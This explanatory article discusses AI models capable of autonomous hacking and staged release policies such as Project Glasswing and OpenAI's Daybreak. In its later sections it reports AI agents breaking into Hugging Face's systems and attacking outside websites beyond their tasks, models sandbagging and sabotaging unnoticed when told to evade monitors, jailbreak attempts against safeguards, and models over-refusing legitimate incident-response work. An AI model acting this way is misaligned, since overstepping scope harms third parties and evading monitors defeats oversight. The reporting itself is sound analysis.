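# AI models that can hack on their own, and whether to release them

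## What AI hacking is and how a model can be released

AI hacking is the use of artificial intelligence models to find flaws in software and exploit them to break into computer systems. These are large language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their skill at hacking grew out of their skill at writing and correcting code. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as its most capable model to date, but refused to release it to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that no major developer had withheld a system as too dangerous since 2019. Anthropic instead gave the model to a small group of organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its rival OpenAI has since limited who may use its strongest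 models for security research. Security experts, governments and the companies themselves disagree about whether such limits are right and whether they work. Much of that disagreement depends on how software flaws are found and repaired, and on what a developer can do with a model besides publishing or withholding it.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Most vulnerabilities start as ordinary programming mistakes, which can go unnoticed in working code for years.

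Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. The flaw dates from 2017 and lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it with an AI tool that analyses source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. He told the Linux security team on 23 March 2026.

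*Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, a notice from UCLA's security office, gives the dates of what happened next. The kernel's developers added a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, to the main code on 1 April. The vulnerability was disclosed publicly on 29 April, and within 24 hours a working exploit was on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 1 May CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used in practice and gave federal agencies until 15 May to deal with it, according to *CVE-2026-31431*, an unofficial copy of the entry. The listing gives little indication of the scale of the attacks, and the field for use by ransomware gangs reads "unknown" in the CISA notice reproduced by CVEfeed (2026).

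A patch doesn't protect a machine until it is installed. Most people get Linux as a distribution, a packaged version from one of several suppliers, and each supplier has to add the fix and send it out. CyberScoop wrote that the major distributions had issued patches before Theori's disclosure, but Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, reported in *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* that some had not yet shipped updates when the exploit was already public. Once a supplier had shipped the update, each machine's owner still had to install it.

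Attackers have an advantage during two periods along this path. The first is before a patch exists. A vulnerability that attackers know about or use during this period is a zero-day, though journalists often use the word for any flaw that the maker had not known about, as in the headline on Copy Fail. The second is between the patch's release and its installation. The patch itself can help attackers during this period, because a skilled reader can work out from the corrected code what was wrong with the old code.

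Attackers can exploit the same flaw both before and after a patch is released. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a vulnerability in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before any patch existed, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. One group used the SharePoint flaws to deploy ransomware.

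The time available to defenders has shrunk. Google's threat researchers track the average time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation, which Help Net Security reports was 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, records a further drop. When Google Cloud announced the report, it estimated the latest figure at minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploited flaws an average of a week before a patch was released. The average covers only flaws that were exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for a long time can pull it down, so it doesn't show what happens to a typical flaw.

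VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) instead counts from the day a flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Attackers had used 28.96% of the flaws in its 2025 count on or before that day. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that not all of these were zero-days, because some had appeared in public advisories before they were listed. Both sets of figures show how fast attackers already were before Mythos Preview.

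The standard way to shorten the gap between a patch's release and its installation is to install it sooner. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to patch within hours, not days, and to replace or take offline any internet-facing system that they cannot patch. This advice is demanding, and the gap may never close for the hundreds of millions of small embedded devices that, according to a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, owners cannot easily update.

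### Why one skill serves attack and defence

A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. To judge how urgent the repair is, the defender often has to check whether the flaw can be exploited, and the surest way is to build an exploit. An attacker does the same work, then uses the exploit.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model of that name, announced on 5 November 2026, as a single product for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. Press accounts of one of its trial projects show how closely attack and defence overlap. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* says that CyberScoop reported the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, while TechCrunch reported the effort prepared patches for 948 potential issues. Since the number is the same, the two accounts presumably describe the same work.

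Defenders have to patch every machine, because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. This is why Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that one risk after Mythos is that known flaws become easier to turn into exploits. A model that writes these exploits quickly gives owners less time to install a patch, even if it never discovers a new flaw.

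Some developers are trying to separate offensive from defensive abilities within the model itself. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have weaker offensive and better defensive abilities. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training is a good balance of cost and effect but cannot eliminate the risk. Other developers keep the hacking ability in the model and control who can use it.

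### Three levels of AI help

How much a model changes hacking depends on how much of the work it does.

At the lowest level, an AI model gives advice. A person asks what a piece of code does or why an attempt failed, reads the answer and carries out every step by hand. The person's skill and time still limit what they can do.

At the next level the model performs single steps, such as the search that turned up Copy Fail. CERT Polska, a Polish cyber-response team, also found six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers with help from OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the researchers directed that work and tested the findings on real systems, while the AI sped up the analysis. The human share of the work can be very small. InfoQ reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening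 to find a serious kind of flaw and had complete, working exploits by morning. An exploit is only one part of an intrusion, though. Somebody still has to choose a target, deliver the exploit and move from the first machine to the ones that matter.

At the highest level, called autonomous cyber-offence, the model finds targets or flaws and carries out an attack through many steps, with little or no human direction. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is the set of tools, prompts and control program built around a model so that it can carry out a task. The scaffold runs a command the model has written, returns the output and waits for the next command. Over many rounds, the model can explore a network, try something, read the error message and change its plan. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), two OpenAI models given only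 a goal took over the protected part of a simulated company network. However, Help Net Security notes that no human defenders were watching the network and that the models' safeguards were off.

The levels overlap. At Crossed Swords, a NATO-linked exercise in 2026, participants built AI agents (models in scaffolds) and worked alongside them as operators, under human oversight. The same model can also work at every level, depending on its scaffold and which requests it refuses, so a developer who releases a model to give advice may also be releasing the capabilities of the other levels.

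### The range of release options

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, then at the AI company Hugging Face, set out six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) builds on her work and says that release is often discussed as a choice between open and closed, which it calls a false dichotomy. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) still uses her range to describe how firms behave.

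A slightly different set of release steps fits current practice for models that can hack. The steps differ mostly in where the model's weights are kept. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. In every step but the last, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send their requests there.

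| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still see | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | A small team of its own researchers and testers | All use | Yes |
| Internal use | Staff across the company, and AI agents working for them | All use that it chooses to record | Yes |
| Chosen partners | Organisations that it invites | Requests and answers, within the terms agreed | Yes, for future use |
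| Vetted users | People and organisations that apply and pass checks | Requests and answers, tied to a verified identity | Yes, account by account |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, with less certainty about who is asking | Yes, for future use |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | No |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because it was not good enough at staying within the scope and authorisation of its tasks. An unreleased model can still do harm. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents over the summer in which their models slipped past security controls and attacked outside websites.

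Internal use is a separate stage of release, though it draws less attention than a launch. Before Anthropic let Mythos Preview work as an agent more widely inside the company, it ran a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that monitors its models' internal tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

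Project Glasswing is the leading example of release to chosen partners. The argument for starting with a small group predates Mythos. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a developer serving a small, selected group has more time to notice a problem and can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption.

Trusted access is the usual name for giving vetted users a version of the model with fewer limits on security work than the public version has. Users apply for it. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has a lower tier called Daybreak Blue and an upper tier called Daybreak Red. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* lists the entry conditions as identity verification and legal attestations, with hardware security keys compulsory for individual accounts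 from September 2026. It also gives OpenAI's own figures for a set of advanced attack-related requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model offered in Daybreak Red, completed 95% of them, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% for Daybreak Blue users and 1.5% for the public. OpenAI made the specialised model by training Sol to refuse less, so much of the difference probably comes from fewer refusals rather than greater knowledge. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. For that model, OpenAI added monitoring and more frequent check-ins from the model to the company when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

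A public service depends on safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop or detect harmful use. A developer can also give different users different levels of access to the same model. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for broad release, it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

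Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on general sale in November, less than two weeks after GPT-6 Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that OpenAI sold to everyone the ability it had just restricted to approved teams, and that banks must assume attackers have it too. But the public has that ability only to the extent that people can get past the model's safeguards. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the model's default refusals so far that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The same article also gives PYMNTS some support, because in early tests the new model was worse than the old one at resisting attempts to get round its rules, and OpenAI had to adjust its refusals.

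Withdrawing a hosted model stops only future use. People keep the exploits they have already obtained and the answers they have saved. A competitor can use those answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

Open-weight models are those whose weights the developer has published. Many are not fully open, since the developer may withhold the training data or source code, but the weights are enough to run one. Users can run the model on their own machines and change its settings, which Ding and Anderson note is what attracts hackers. The developer no longer controls how the model is used, and therefore has to take precautions before publishing the weights. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba withheld the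 weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

Commentators cite GPT-2 as the precedent. OpenAI withheld this text generator in February 2019 because it feared the model would be used to mass-produce deceptive and abusive text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment, while some researchers called it a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review recalled. OpenAI published increasingly large versions over nine months, during which it spoke with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It released the full version in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Staged release then meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, none of which could be recalled once published. It now usually means giving one model to a small group first and to wider groups later.

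### Release and leak

A dangerous model can reach people who would misuse it through a release or a leak. A developer that releases a model deliberately widens access, but may later find that a vetted customer is hostile, that the safeguards on a public service fail, or that published weights are more capable than anyone had measured. A leak happens when an outsider or an insider gains access that the developer never granted.

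The harm from a leak depends on what the thief gets. Someone who steals the weights can, like any open-weight user, run and alter the model out of the developer's sight, and the developer cannot recall it. Someone who steals a login gets much less, because the model stays on the developer's servers, where staff may notice the intruder and close the account. Hardware keys like those Daybreak requires make logins harder to steal, but they do not protect the weights.

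## The case for holding back or staging the most capable models

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that defenders should get the strongest models before everyone else does. Neither proposes to keep them from the public for good. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, the company ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview but said that it eventually wanted customers to use models of that class safely and at scale. What the companies defend is an order of release, and their argument has four premises, all of them empirical:

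1. Skill at attacking computer systems grows out of general skill at coding, so a developer who builds a better programmer also builds a better attacker.
2. An ordinary public release gives that skill to attackers and defenders on the same day.
3. Defenders need time to repair and patch the flaws that such a model can find.
4. Giving the model to chosen defenders first buys them that time.

The conclusion also depends on two value judgements that no test can settle: that the added protection is worth what other people lose by waiting, and that a private company should be allowed to decide who waits.

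### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that models get better at hacking as they get better at coding. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. OpenAI's models also improved quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

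Developers may still be able to separate the two skills even though they rise together, and the Chinese developers who are weakening the offensive side of their models are trying to do so. Developers also train some of the hacking skill deliberately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to get better at finding unknown flaws and combining exploits.

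Whether a public release gives attackers a model's hacking ability depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may own the code and be preparing a patch, or may be trying to break into someone else's system, and the request reads the same in both cases. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It called making them both strong and precise a major challenge. One week later it released a model with such abilities to the public, with safeguards it had deliberately made strict even though this made them less precise.

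The premise that defenders need time is the easiest to document. DeepLearning.AI's analysis reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the serious flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, and Anthropic had not yet said how many it had validated. By June Anthropic considered verifying, disclosing and patching flaws to be the bottleneck in security. This bottleneck supports the case for a head start but also limits what a head start can achieve. A partner that found a thousand flaws and repaired fifty would have a list of 950 unrepaired flaws that someone could steal and exploit. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

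The least certain premise is that a limited release gives defenders enough time. Their head start ends when another developer releases a comparable model without limits. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had written in February that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If those forecasts are right, defenders have a year at most. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time. It has concentrated on partners whose software many others rely on, so a repair to that software protects everyone who installs it.

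The companies also gain from limiting access. DeepLearning.AI's analysis says that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has elements of a publicity stunt, and that Anthropic has little to lose by waiting while its model outperforms the competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, which now give security firms a competitive edge. A commercial motive doesn't make the premises false, but it is a reason to want independent evidence, since most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

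### Who may use which model

Since February 2026, both companies have applied this argument one release at a time. The terms below come from their announcements and access pages, except those for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the news site TestingCatalog reported. Bloomberg reported why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Date (2026) | Model | Can the public use it? | Who gets fewer limits on security work |
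|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Yes, with safeguards | Vetted users, in a pilot of trusted access |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | No | Verified defenders, as OpenAI widened its scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | No | About 150 more organisations |
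| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Fable 5 only; a weaker model answers security requests | Project Glasswing partners, who get Mythos 5 |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | No | Approved Daybreak Red customers |
| 21 August | Claude Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a code scanner | No | Business customers, who receive its findings but cannot instruct the model |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, with safeguards | A small group of testers |
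| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No | Security teams that Anthropic accepts into its verification programme |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | No | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, with safeguards | Daybreak Red organisations |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Fable 5.2 only | Vetted organisations, which get Mythos 5.2 |

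### How Project Glasswing works

The eleven partners Anthropic named at the launch are mostly large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others are the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The 40-plus further organisations build or maintain critical software. Partners may scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic also expected them to examine compiled programs without the source code, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests (simulated attacks that reveal a system's weak points).

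Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners, who in return share what they learn as far as they can. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) they send and $125 per million they receive. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. It promised a public report within 90 days.

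When the model finds a flaw, Anthropic reports it to the software's maintainers and publishes the details only after a fix is in place. For many of the flaws still unfixed at launch, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the finding. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the hash. Outsiders would otherwise have little way to check a claim about thousands of secret flaws, though a hash proves only that a document existed, not that the flaw it describes is serious.

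The expansion on 2 June added organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Without a full list, outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic chose the organisations where early access would do the most good.

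Security teams can now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access and said Glasswing's members would move into one of them, Specialized Access.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry and with suspected distillation. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacks these cyber safeguards. Three days after the release, Anthropic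 suspended both versions under a US export-control directive, but has since restored them.

If Anthropic sends both innocent and harmful security requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, it doesn't have to work out whether a user who asks about "my code" is honest. This fallback means that security workers outside the programme lose the stronger model for the work they want it for. Most other people barely notice, since early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

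The arrangement works only if users cannot get round the classifiers. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. But the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks altogether and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch an attempt before anyone uses the method widely.

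Anthropic needs records to do that. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and promised not to train new models on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the rule now has an exception for some vetted security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would retain none of their data. They can keep that agreement until Anthropic has a monitoring system that works with data stored on the customer's side. These customers have the strongest hacking model Anthropic offers, but Anthropic has no stored traffic of theirs to search if something goes wrong.

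Developers can also give people a model's results without giving them access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. A customer of Claude Security chooses a body of code, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask for an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. This approach reaches far more defenders than Glasswing does. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the approach's safety depends heavily on customers scanning only code they own.

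The restricted models are no longer clearly ahead of the public ones in raw ability. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off on CyScenarioBench, one of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic runs. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. The safeguards are therefore the main barrier between Opus 5.5 customers and a level of hacking skill that Anthropic had recently reserved for those organisations.

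### OpenAI's thresholds and Daybreak

OpenAI ties its limits to written thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what precautions a model needs. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the Critical level. A model reaches it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Critical models therefore differ from High ones mainly in how widely they can succeed and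 how little help they need.

Neither definition contains a number, so each rating is a judgement. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. The evidence included working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, built from previously unknown flaws. In a separate test, the model found and used two unknown flaws on its own initiative. These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws independently, but weaker evidence that it could succeed against "many" systems. OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating out of caution despite that doubt.

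A model rated Critical can still be released to the public. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. The company wanted to sell the model, and it also made the decision that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

The rating slowed work on Astra before release. OpenAI stopped internal activities involving the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and many were still on hold eleven days later. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

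The public version of Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model provide a further check on the attempts it doesn't refuse. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. It warned that these precautions would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

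OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced security functions from the first testers to Daybreak Blue users. In November, its overview of Daybreak still listed Astra with standard safeguards for Blue users, who get reduced refusals only on other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Organisations in Daybreak Red get reduced refusals on Astra too, but individuals cannot apply for Red.

Daybreak grew out of February's trusted access pilot, for which OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits. OpenAI now offers defenders $1 billion, according to its *Daybreak* page. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. The reduced refusals are off by default, so employees are less likely to use them by accident. No contract or purchase guarantees access. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability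 to strengthen the wider security community. That last criterion is broad enough to give OpenAI much of the power over defenders that Axios describes.

OpenAI reserves its specialised models for the smallest group of users. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and that even organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it. On a test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them.

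### Withholding a model for its own conduct

The argument about defenders' time concerns people who would misuse a model. OpenAI also prepares for a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of this second danger, since the model did not reliably stay within its tasks. OpenAI's list of models for Daybreak includes GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, the original Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

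Vetting users does little to control a model that attacks systems outside its assignment. A bank authorized to test its own network could find that the model had also attacked a supplier's. The reason for withholding the model remains after rivals develop equally capable ones, because their progress does not make it more reliable. Its poor conduct justifies withholding it from everyone until the developer has corrected it, including defenders who would otherwise get early access as a head start.

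During one of OpenAI's security evaluations, its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and built a test from the evaluation's hardest tasks, adding decoy targets around them to see whether a model targeted the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to what people had authorised. Within a month, it was holding back the next version over concerns about alignment, so good conduct in one model doesn't guarantee that its successor will behave as well.

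ETV Bharat reports that, without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the permitted scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous specialised model. That still leaves about seven failures in every 10,000 tests, and an agent working in a large organisation may take thousands of actions a day.

Tests of how models behave also become harder to trust as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found these weaknesses largely by telling the model to avoid detection, and in other tests Astra broke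 security rules less often than Sol.

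## The case for wide access, including open weights

Opponents of restricted release want different things. Some want the models that run on a developer's servers to stop refusing ordinary security work. Others want open weights, so that they can keep using a model no matter what its developer or a government decides. A few doubt that the danger was ever large enough to justify the restrictions.

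### Defenders left with weaker tools

Restricting access to a strong model helps attackers if they can still use it and most defenders cannot. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) is the best-known statement of this case. It argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI "need access to models with comparable capabilities", and that open-weight models let many separate teams find and repair flaws. It compares such models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is open for anyone to inspect. The comparison fails for repairs, because software users want security updates, but someone who misuses a model has no reason to install a safer version.

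Signatory counts differ because the list kept growing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* gives 25 at publication. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft gave more than 270 on 3 August. The figure of more than 70 in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* presumably comes from an earlier list.

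The signatories were addressing Washington more than Anthropic. Tom's Hardware notes that the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The signatories oppose a ban on open weights, but they do not ask any company to publish a particular model. Eight of Anthropic's eleven named partners in Project Glasswing signed, if Amazon's signature is counted for its cloud business. OpenAI, which restricts its own cyber models, also signed. Companies can evidently support open weights in general and still want some models withheld.

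Many signatories also gain from open models. None of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed later. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

The most concrete evidence for the defenders' argument comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. In July its security team was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents and had a log of more than 17,000 events. The team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys, which meant sending a model large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator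 from an attacker, blocked these requests. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own machines. The team finished in hours work that it said usually takes days, and no attack data or stolen credentials left the company's systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun using open-source models to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

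Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on X that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions. In an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), he said that open models are the fastest way to give everyone the capabilities attackers already have. Hugging Face is more cautious in its own disclosure. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

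The Hugging Face case is evidence against imprecise safeguards on public models, but much weaker evidence on whether Anthropic should have given Mythos to everyone. The company's team needed a model that would not refuse, but it didn't need one as strong as Mythos. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, a model already on public sale.

Developers answer this complaint with trusted access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program within a week of the company's disclosure. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, who wants developers to replace blanket refusals with "controlled capability allocation" while keeping the safeguards. Developers have reason to be careful, because attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating an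 attack as defensive work. But vetting helps a company only if the company applied before it was attacked, and even a vetted user of a hosted model has to send sensitive evidence to someone else's servers.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders creates an "asymmetric disadvantage" when attackers can still get capable models. Until attackers can get a comparable model, the case for giving defenders a head start still holds.

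### Power in a few hands

A company that decides who gets the strongest security tools also partly decides who is secure. *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (Provos, 2026) applies this concern to everyone who builds on a hosted model. Niels Provos, a security researcher who develops an open-source system for running AI agents, argues that a system should never have to trust such a model. The vendor can raise the price, withdraw the model or make it refuse more requests, and the customer has no copy to fall back on. In one vulnerability assessment that he calls routine, the model refused to continue after two of the seven steps.

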